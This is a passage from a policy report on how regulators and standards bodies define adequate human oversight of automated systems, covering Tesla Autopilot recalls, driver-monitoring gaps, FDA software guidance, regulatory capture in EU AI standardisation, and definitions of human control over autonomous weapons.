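| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. Some drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's own test of engagement. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on driver engagement with a system that could be used almost anywhere. It also noted that Autopilot resisted manual steering and stopped steering when the driver overrode it, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

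In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. It conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The NTSB had said much the same about the steering-wheel sensor more than six years earlier.

The remedy was a five-part software update. One part, according to NHTSA, offered drivers a new way to switch on Autopilot. With this option, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control. Otherwise, drivers could believe the car was still steering when it was only keeping its speed. NHTSA had counted 111 crashes of roughly that kind.

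Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested updated cars with the interior camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

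By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result of its inquiry into the update's effectiveness.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act after NBC News identified 43 videos of people who seemed to be asleep in moving Teslas, including 17 from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NHTSA was also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires the driver's full attention. In March, the agency escalated an inquiry into 3.2 million cars over whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver.

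### What a camera can miss

Ford's BlueCruise does much of what the NTSB asked for in 2017. Its hands-free mode works only on approved roads, and a camera monitors the driver's head and eyes. Two Fords with BlueCruise engaged still drove into stationary cars in February and March 2024, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how the drivers got past the camera.

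In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. The driver looked up at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each glance reset the timer for the next warning. At almost 75 miles an hour, the car travelled about 13 metres during each 0.4-second glance.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and told them to look at a phone there. The system recorded the person as looking through the windscreen.

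Attention was now the criterion in both the American and the European approaches, so the thresholds became more important.

| System or rule | What it monitors | When it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, as NHTSA described it in 2017 | Hands on the wheel | Chime 15 seconds after a first visual warning, which itself comes after a varying delay |
| United Nations rule for lane-keeping, due in 2018 | Hands on the wheel | Visual warning after 15 seconds, controlled switch-off after a minute |
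| Ford BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Eyes on the road | First warning after 5 seconds of looking away; a brief glance at the road usually resets the timer |
| Euro NCAP, for its top safety ratings | Eyes on the road | Warning after 3 seconds, or after 10 seconds in total out of 30; only a 2-second look at the road resets the timer |

Euro NCAP is a European programme that rates new cars. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that met its standard should have given an additional warning. It is less certain that this would have saved anyone, because the driver had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and had gone back to the screen both times.

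In April 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation (NTSB, 2026). It said the systems should add up short glances away from the road and tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States had no standard when the NTSB reported. NHTSA has continued its research and told the NTSB that it had the expertise to write a standard alone, after the engineering body SAE International had shown little interest in helping.

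### An investigator that pays none of the costs

The NTSB was right about Autopilot earlier than NHTSA. Both are government agencies, but the NTSB is not a regulator. It has told Congress that it sets no operating standards and certifies no equipment. It can publish findings, make recommendations and rate the responses to them as unacceptable, but the FAA, NHTSA or a manufacturer has to make any changes.

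This makes it easier for the NTSB to be strict. The NTSB would not be held responsible if frequent alerts annoyed drivers into switching the system off, or if a redesign made cars more expensive. NHTSA has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and a manufacturer can challenge the finding in court. When the FAA withholds approval, an airliner stays out of service, and airlines and Congress complain to the agency.

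The NTSB can also leave the hardest decision to others. Its 2026 recommendation asks for alerts "at intervals that minimize eyes-off-road duration". Taken literally, this would require an alert the moment a driver glanced at a mirror, which the NTSB surely doesn't want. NHTSA would have to choose how many seconds a driver may look away before an alert, and defend that choice.

However, the burden of acting can't fully explain NHTSA's record. In 2017, the NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to define the data that partly automated cars should record and to require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven. This would have given NHTSA better evidence without obliging it to ban anything. NHTSA began collecting crash reports in 2021, but it dropped a planned step towards a rule on data recording in 2025 and still had no such rule in 2026. The NTSB closed its 2017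 recommendations on data and classified the responses to them as unacceptable.

NHTSA itself lacked this data when it reviewed Autopilot. It could not establish the actual crash rate because Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police report.

### The clinician who can check the software

In medicine, whether a clinician can check the basis for software's advice helps determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the software before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from this review by excluding it from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend the clinician to rely primarily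 on them.

The agency therefore examines software less when it thinks more highly of the person overseeing it. Boeing's hazard class worked similarly, in that a favourable view of pilots reduced the protection MCAS needed, though it did not exempt MCAS from review.

In guidance from September 2022, the FDA read the exclusion narrowly. It wanted developers to explain the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and to tell the clinician what patient information was missing. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or that advised on an urgent decision, would count as a device, because automation bias makes clinicians more likely to accept a single answer or one given when they are in a hurry.

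Suppose a program recommends antibiotics and gives its reasons, and the doctor has an hour to choose. The program might not need review if it lists three suitable drugs, but under the 2022 guidance it would have counted as a device if it named only one.

In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, arguing that the agency had added conditions Congress had not written. The objection has some merit, since the act mentions neither single recommendations nor automation bias. But the act does require that clinicians be able to review the advice independently, and automation bias is one of the main reasons they might fail to do so.

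The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as part of an effort to cut unnecessary regulation and encourage innovation. The change does not apply to urgent decisions, where a clinician may have no time to review the recommendation.

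This changes the exception more than the criterion. The FDA does not need to ask Congress before withdrawing a promise not to enforce. In the meantime, the developer will usually be the first to judge whether only one drug is appropriate, which is part of what the clinician was meant to check.

Neither version sets a numerical threshold, such as a minimum review time or a maximum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians may accept. The evidence mostly concerns what the software discloses. A developer could therefore satisfy the guidance with a clear explanation that busy doctors never open, much as Boeing could satisfy the guidance that applied to it with a simulator that left out the alarms.

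It is too early to know whether the revision was a mistake. Makers of medical devices must report certain malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, but makers of excluded software generally do not have to. The FDA trusted doctors to notice wrong advice from this software, but without such reports it might be slow to learn if they began to accept it.

### Judging the judgements afterwards

The Boeing 737 MAX and Tesla Autopilot cases are well known because people died. Investigators don't write long reports about assumptions that turned out to be right, so the investigated cases are a poor guide to how often agencies misjudge whether a person can supervise a machine.

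Suppose an agency approves 100 systems and makes a sound judgement about the human overseer in 90 cases. Five of the 10 bad judgements lead to disasters, and so does one of the 90 sound ones, through bad luck. Investigators examine only the six disasters and find a bad judgement behind five. A reader of their reports would think the agency errs 83% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

Rejected systems are even harder to learn from. If NHTSA had wrongly blocked Autopilot in 2017, no crash would have revealed the mistake. Crash data also leave out the crashes that drivers prevent. In the 109 frontal crashes in NHTSA's data, many drivers failed to react to hazards they could have seen. The data don't show how many other drivers did react, or how often people driving without Autopilot miss the same hazards.

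Hindsight is a different problem. To a reader who knows that 346 people died in the MCAS crashes, the missing alarms in Boeing's simulator look like an obvious omission, but leaving them out may have seemed a reasonable simplification at the time. The NTSB's assessment of Ford also relies a little on hindsight, because it compared cars from 2022 with a Euro NCAP protocol dated October 2025, more than a year after the crashes.

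Warnings issued before the event are better evidence because hindsight did not influence them. The NTSB criticised the steering-wheel sensor in September 2017, and all 956 crashes in NHTSA's later review occurred from 2018 onwards. The 2002 study on human error long predates MCAS. In both cases the agency had a specific reason to doubt its view of the overseer but did not test that view.

Near misses can also correct judgments about whether a person can supervise a machine, if someone records them properly. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before they realised the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut the power to the trim, restored it, saw the problem return almost immediately and cut the power again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed safely.

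Judged by the outcome, the crew's oversight succeeded on that flight. But Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the problem at once, and this crew did not. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer, and the aircraft flew again with the faulty reading uncorrected.

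## Whose interests shape the definitions?

Boeing gained from the assumption that pilots would respond to a fault immediately, because it allowed a simpler design. But the FAA's guidance already permitted that assumption, so the gain doesn't prove that Boeing was responsible for the assumption. Definitions of adequate oversight raise the same difficulty. It is often easy to show that a company or ministry wanted a lenient definition and helped write it, but showing that it changed the definition requires knowing what the text would otherwise have been.

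### Capture, proof and reputation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each member of the public very little, so only the firms organise. This is the classic account of *regulatory capture*, in which a public body comes to serve those it is meant to judge.

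Stigler tested his theory on a threshold, the weight limits for lorries, which differed greatly between American states in the early 1930s. He found higher limits where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so competed less with lorries. States with better roads also had higher limits, so engineering mattered, but it did not determine the limits alone.

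Regulatory capture theory predicts human oversight criteria that established companies can meet cheaply, such as manuals and stop buttons, with vague thresholds and wide exceptions. However, a large company might also welcome an expensive requirement that kept smaller rivals out. Capture could therefore explain either a strict or a lenient standard, which makes claims of capture hard to refute.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more proof of capture. They argue that a critic should state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The critic should also show that the industry intended that shift and could plausibly have caused it. Suppose a draft standard capped the number of emergency calls per dispatcher and the final version did not.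 The critic would need evidence that the cap would save lives, both versions of the text, and a record of the companies' efforts to remove the cap.

*Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's earlier book on the FDA, concentrates on a different motive, an agency's desire to be seen as competent and protective by legislators, scientists, companies and the public. When an approved drug injures people, everyone can see the agency's mistake, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify. So an agency may be stricter than the industry would like. That motive weakens if someone else takes the blame, as happens when an overseer becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

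| Account | What to expect in an oversight standard | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler on capture | Criteria that established companies can meet cheaply, or costly ones that exclude their rivals | Established companies press for a text and repeatedly lose |
| Carpenter and Moss on proof | Where capture is real, successive texts move towards the industry's position after it acts | The wording predates the industry's efforts, or another cause explains it |
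| Carpenter on reputation | Strict rules where the public would blame the agency for a failure, looser ones elsewhere | The agency stays lenient after a failure for which the public blames it |

### The ministry as customer

A defence ministry wants weapons it can use, and some weapon failures harm it more than others. The navy may lose a ship if a gun is unreliable. But if a gun works perfectly and gives its officer only four seconds to approve each target, it may kill a fishing crew, and most of that harm falls on people outside the ministry. A ministry that followed its own interests would therefore be stricter about reliability than about human judgment.

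The published policies fit this prediction. The US directive and Britain's JSP 936 both come closer to setting thresholds for reliability or performance than for human control, and JSP 936 demands less explanation of a system's recommendations than the ministry's scientists did.

Engineers with no stake in the weapon might have written much the same definitions, because reliability is easier to measure than judgment and the decisions of modern AI models are hard to explain. Earlier drafts with officials' comments could help to establish whether such a stake influenced the wording, but neither ministry appears to have published any.

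### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who appeared to take part in the committee.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
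| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these four groups | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, mostly one per firm. Nearly a quarter came from American firms, which sent larger teams. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei.

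They searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had described as members and a few from sources such as conference pages. They could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the combined share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 missing people were. The group sees no reason to suspect bias in who declares membership online, but consultants may be more likely to do so than civil servants because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients.

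The European Commission later cited a different count, from a survey of participants that a task group within JTC 21 began in March 2025. The Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The results are on an internal platform that the public can't access.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Some of the survey's "independents" may have been self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as corporate. The corporate share in the campaign group's count also falls to 38% without its 24 consultants. But a consultant's interests depend on who is paying, and consultants on the committee do not have to declare their clients publicly.

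A headcount is a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and each forms its position in a national committee. Two of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and "all have the same line manager".

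Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to the same study. This gave Microsoft less influence than three votes would, because a delegation leader has to present the position agreed at home, but leaders can still influence how that position develops.

Many people on the lists do little of the work. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Five well-prepared civil-society experts could therefore have more influence than the percentages suggest, if they could commit the time.

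### Open to anyone who can pay for the time

CEN and CENELEC reply that the process is open and that decisions need consensus. They describe participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, with small firms, academics and charities alongside industry. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) confirms that anyone in a member country may comment at the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body. The Commission adds that companies are the standards' main users and have much of the expertise. At the committee's plenary in November 2025, its officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts.

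Anyone can apply to join a national standards body, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that the expert's employer pays the membership fee. At a hearing in March, Guido De Jongh, an adviser at the trade union confederation ETUC, objected that fees kept non-commercial bodies out and that businesses had historically developed standards for themselves, without social or ethical needs in mind, according to a summary by the EESC (2026).

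The fee may be a smaller obstacle than other barriers to participation. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with people involved in the standards and civil-society groups. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it took, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. The sample was small, partly because committee members' names are generally not public.

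Later testimony supports these findings. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi said that combining colleagues' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. A large company can pay someone to do that job for years, and it often has an internal policy to offer as a first draft. A non-profit that joins nine months later has to argue for changes to a text that others have already agreed on.

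The EU pays for some participation. European law recognises four interests that need support: consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The four organisations that represent these interests receive a combined average of about €4.2 million a year, of which the trade union body ETUC gets €366,000. This money covers every subject from AI to machinery. The organisations have no vote on the standards, but they have some influence. The small-business body leads the working group on risk and quality management, ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group.

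The consensus rule also depends on who is present when a draft is written. When CEN and CENELEC handed six late drafts to a small group in October 2025, they required members to be "already-active experts". This was a sensible way to save time, but it favoured people whose employers had been paying for their involvement. Insiders objected as well as campaigners. The leaders of several AI standards projects asked for the consensus process to be restored, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025).

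Participation matters more here than for most products. Galvagna points out that EU legislators usually set the politically important limits themselves, such as a boat's maximum noise in decibels, and leave engineers to work out how to meet them. Article 14 sets almost no such limits for human oversight, so committee members have to make choices that a parliament would normally make.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

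In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission must ensure that their drafting is open, accountable and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the representation of society's interests.

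In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it described CEN and CENELEC as private organisations responsible for their own internal rules. It said it did not hold the minutes or the experts' affiliations, although some of its officials can log in to the committee's document platform. The platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them.

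The legal dispute was over whether a 2024 court ruling, which found that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards, also covers drafts and minutes. The Commission argued that it does not, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished version. It also argued that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

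The Commission also rejected the rules that apply to its own expert groups, whose members must have no conflict of interest. Those rules would bar AI providers from the committee and deprive it of their expertise. This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weaker one against disclosure, since a consultant could name a client and stay on the committee.

In a decision on 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

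This clears the Commission's conduct, which was the subject of the inquiry. It doesn't establish whether the committee is balanced or whether companies have weakened any particular standard.

### Access, data and staff

Technical bodies also depend on companies for information. The AI security institutes test the newest models because laboratories agree to provide them, and NHTSA had to judge Autopilot largely from crashes that Tesla's cars had reported. An agency in this position may avoid questions that would make a company less cooperative.

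METR, an independent body, admitted that such a worry had influenced parts of its report on OpenAI. This is the clearest evidence that the worry can affect a text. State institutes have made no similar admission, but they face the same pressure whenever companies can choose whether to give them access.

People have moved between the institutes and the laboratories. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and founded the research group from which METR grew, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic.

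These moves can help the institutes, because someone who has worked in a laboratory knows where its supervision is weak. They may also bring in a laboratory's view of what is practical, or give officials a reason not to offend a future employer. Four well-known cases can't show how common either effect is. Neither institute appears to have set a threshold for human overseers, so the moves can't be blamed for loosening one. Capture could explain the apparent lack of a threshold, but the institutes' focus on security risks would explain it just as well.

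An agency can reduce its dependence by paying for its own expertise. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which also has people on JTC 21, to assess earlier standards. For the AI standards, it chose its own AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre.

### Budgets, mandates and appointments

Governments can change how strictly an agency judges without changing its definitions. In the United States, the Pentagon halved the staff of its weapons testing office, the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of helping industry, and the FDA relaxed its guidance on medical software three years after an industry group petitioned it. The FDA case comes closest to the pattern Carpenter and Moss describe. But the group had wanted the FDA to withdraw the whole guidance, and the commissioner who changed part of it was already pursuing deregulation.

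A change that a government makes openly is different from capture, because voters may want faster approvals and can remove a government that goes too far. Capture is a greater danger when the same person controls both a decision and the advice on it. In the UK Ministry of Defence, the second permanent secretary can approve the AI projects with the highest ethical risk and also chairs the panel that gives the ministry outside advice on AI ethics.

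In Europe, the political struggle is over who writes the rules. The Commission has proposed a new law on standardisation, which Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, describes as an overhaul of key parts of the system. The proposal's subjects include transparency, inclusiveness and common specifications (rules the Commission can write itself when standards fall short).

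Industry groups had already objected to an earlier proposal on common specifications, warning in the *Joint statement Common Specifications* of a "parallel structure" that would undermine an "industry-led" system. The term "industry-led" fits poorly with the claim that no interest dominates. The consumer body ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law and fundamental rights, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. Each side prefers the arrangement in which it expects to have more influence, but either could still be right about the public interest.

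### Whether the wording changed

Large technology companies did not simply get their way in one JTC 21 dispute whose outcome is known. According to an expert who sat on both committees, "Big Tech" pushed hard to make an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. Other experts raised much the same objections as the JRC had to international standards in general, and one warned that ISO/IEC 42001's definition of risk could have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profit.

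The committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and in October 2026 it cited a separate European one, EN 18286. Stigler's theory poorly predicted the content of this standard. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that companies wanted delay, though nobody has published proof.

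No comparable record is public for human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and successive drafts of the oversight clauses and the comments on them do not appear to be available. The most useful comparison would be between the earlier combined draft, which ETUC expected to go to public enquiry on 23 January 2026, and the separate oversight draft made public in July. Readers could see whether a test for automation bias had become stricter or weaker between the two, and might learn from the comments who had asked for the change.

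The Commission's own checklist for harmonised standards partly shapes the wording. Under the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the organisation involved. This steers drafters towards displays and override buttons and away from the number and skill of the people who use them. A company that sells such systems would probably welcome that, but the rule applies to harmonised standards in general, so it can be explained without any lobbying over human oversight. The checklist also requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which should make a vague threshold harder to defend.

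Colorado's process was more open. The state published its draft rules in August 2026 and the adopted version in November, and the industry association CCIA's request for a narrower definition is also public. Anyone can compare the three texts to see whether the state moved towards the association's position. Even if it did, that would not prove that the request caused the change, because others may have asked for the same thing or officials may have thought of it themselves.

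## Are in-house standards stricter or looser than independent ones?

Colorado's successive drafts can show whether the state loosened its own rules, but not whether an independent body would have written stricter ones. That comparison would require two bodies to judge the same system on the same question, using similar evidence, which rarely happens.

The dispute over glyphosate, a common weedkiller, shows how a careless comparison misleads. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to be, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later took a similar view. People on each side accused the other of bias. Bias may have played a part, but the disagreement alone doesn't prove it, because the agencies considered different evidence and asked different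 questions. The cancer agency relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while the European authority also used manufacturers' unpublished studies and assessed only the active ingredient. The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators must also ask whether it is likely to do so at the doses people encounter. Even two groups linked to the WHO gave different answers, as a 2016 joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's food agency found a cancer risk from glyphosate in food unlikely.

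"Strict" is also ambiguous. A standard can be strict in its wording, its threshold, its required proof or its enforcement, which includes how freely it allows exceptions. Suppose a campaign group insists on "full human control" of a weapon, while a ministry asks only for "appropriate" control but runs 300 simulated attacks and refuses to field a weapon that fails. The group's standard is stricter in wording, but the ministry's is stricter in proof and enforcement. Neither standard has a threshold until someone decides how many of the 300 attacks the operator must handle correctly.

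### Mission, loyalty and inside knowledge

People who argue that in-house bodies are looser usually start with their mission. A defence laboratory works for the ministry that wants the weapon, so its scientists may come to see delay as something to avoid even if nobody tells them to. Loyalty to colleagues also discourages strictness. An engineer who finds the oversight inadequate risks much more than an academic who reaches the same conclusion, because the engineer may have to tell colleagues that years of their work can't go into service, and will meet them again on the next project.

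In-house staff know things that outsiders don't. They may have seen classified trials in which the operator approved the wrong target, or know that crews on night watch skip a step the manual requires. Some work for agencies that can refuse to approve a faulty system, while a university group that finds the same fault can only publish its findings.

An agency with the power to refuse may also be less likely to judge strictly, because it has to answer for the consequences. The NTSB, which can't order a recall, was stricter about Tesla's Autopilot than NHTSA, the regulator with that power.

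Independent bodies have interests of their own. A group that campaigns for a treaty needs a demand simple enough for diplomats to support. Researchers can probably publish evidence of a striking failure of human oversight more easily than evidence that the overseers did well.

### Seven definitions of control over weapons

Weapons allow the closest comparison, because in-house and independent bodies have both tried to define human control over them. Article 36, the British campaign group that popularised "meaningful human control", starts from the premise that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control. Article 36 (2016) lists four requirements for control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Article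 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It describes three types of control. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example to certain targets or a certain area. They can control its surroundings by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and step in.

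In May 2021 the ICRC went further and asked states to adopt new binding law. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and require effective human supervision.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is one of the most practical academic attempts to define adequate human oversight of AI. A team led from the University of Southern Denmark wrote it, with contributions from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields.

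| Source | Does it prohibit any weapons? | Does it set a measurable limit on human control? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | No |
| British policy and JSP 936 | Yes, those without context-appropriate human involvement | No |
| NATO's six dimensions | No | No, each project fills in the blanks |
| Article 36 | Yes, those that target people and those that users cannot sufficiently understand or limit | No |
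| Boulanin and colleagues, for SIPRI and the ICRC | No, but they argue that limits are needed | They cite a staffing formula without recommending it as a rule |
| ICRC, 2021 | Yes, unpredictable weapons and those that target people | No, it names the kinds of limit but gives no figures |
| The AutoPractices Project | No | No |

The American, NATO and AutoPractices texts leave both questions open. The British ban is hard to apply because a reader must first know what human involvement the context calls for. Only Article 36 and the ICRC would forbid a class of weapon that an outsider could recognise, namely weapons that target people.

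No source sets a firm minimum. Article 36 admits that its own list gives no "immediate answers" about how much control is sufficient. It also rightly points out that somebody still has to define the control required, whether a policy calls it "meaningful", "appropriate" or "sufficient".

### The same three weapons under different rules

Applying the rules to the same weapons shows more precisely where they differ.

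| Weapon | US directive | Article 36 and the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles unless an officer stops it | Exempt from senior review | Acceptable if people supervise it and limit where and how long it operates |
| Drones that search 300 square kilometres for any tank | Need senior approval | Acceptable only within limits, for example on area, duration and the presence of civilians |
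| Drones that search for enemy soldiers | Need senior approval | Prohibited |

The two sides hardly differ on the ship's gun. Article 36 says a treaty should not prohibit existing missile defences, because their users can understand what triggers them and control where and how long they operate. The two sides also differ less than expected on the tank-hunting drones. The independent bodies want limits on the search area, but neither says whether 300 square kilometres is too large. Article 36 says that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operation means less control. By that reasoning, a ten-minute search of 30 square kilometres is under more control than an hour's search of 300, but this doesn't establish when control becomes inadequate.

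In-house and independent standards differ sharply over drones that hunt soldiers, partly because they address different questions. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Article 36 helped to found, would ban weapons that target people "even when used with human control", arguing that such systems reduce people to objects. This rule is stricter than the American directive about which weapons a state may use, but it isn't a stricter test of oversight, because no overseer could satisfy it.

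The SIPRI and ICRC researchers give a reason that does concern oversight, which is that a person may be needed to notice when a soldier who was a lawful target has surrendered. They conclude that weapons aimed at people probably always need a human in or on the loop, while some weapons aimed at objects might safely operate without one if the surroundings are controlled well enough. The US directive contains no such minimum.

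Boulanin and colleagues are also stricter about approval that has become a formality. They argue that the weapons involved could be autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems", whereas the US directive still classes them as semi-autonomous. They also hold that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. The broad approach of NATO's HFM-330 group, which covers a system's whole life, might allow that substitution.

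Their report contains the closest thing to a numerical threshold in this literature. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed that a safe team needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one additional safety officer:

**people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1**

Under the formula, ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. An army that followed it would lose one of its main reasons for using swarms, which may be why no ministry appears to have adopted it. Boulanin and colleagues don't include it in their recommendations either, and their workshop exercises suggested that probably no single combination of controls suits every situation. The British and American defence departments take a similar view of controls.

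### Wording against enforcement

Some of the independent demands would change little at first. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that armed forces use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out. A rule requiring these limits would mainly restrict weapons now in development, such as swarms and drones that loiter until they find a target. The rule would still be worth having because the ICRC expects those weapons to erode the present limits.

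The same paper leaves out software that recommends targets for people to approve, which the ICRC addresses separately. The US directive may not cover such software either, so a system like Lavender could fall outside both.

The in-house rules are generally stricter on proof and enforcement. The US directive requires realistic trials, and officials can refuse to field a weapon. Article 36 and the ICRC have no such power, and their proposals need a treaty to become binding. The chair of a UN expert group has drafted a text that combines prohibitions with restrictions in the same way, and the ICRC (2026) sees it as a robust basis for a treaty. Even with a treaty, governments would do much of the judging. Article 36 wants a short treaty that says users must "sufficiently" understand a weapon, and expects later evaluations, including states' own weapon reviews, to decide whether a particular machine-learning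 system passes. In-house bodies would then apply an independent body's wording but probably choose the threshold themselves.

The ICRC's prohibition on unpredictable weapons has the same gap. When the organisation announced the prohibition in 2021, an expert told Defense One to expect a dispute over what counts as "unpredictable". A ministry could accept the prohibition and still judge all its own weapons predictable enough to comply.

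Some academics are less strict than ministries. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), a law article, rejects the idea that more human control is always better, arguing that it may become unnecessary or even make it harder to comply with the law of war. If a machine distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than a tired gunner, an unnecessary human veto could lead to deaths. The US directive is flexible, but it still requires that people be able to exercise some judgement.

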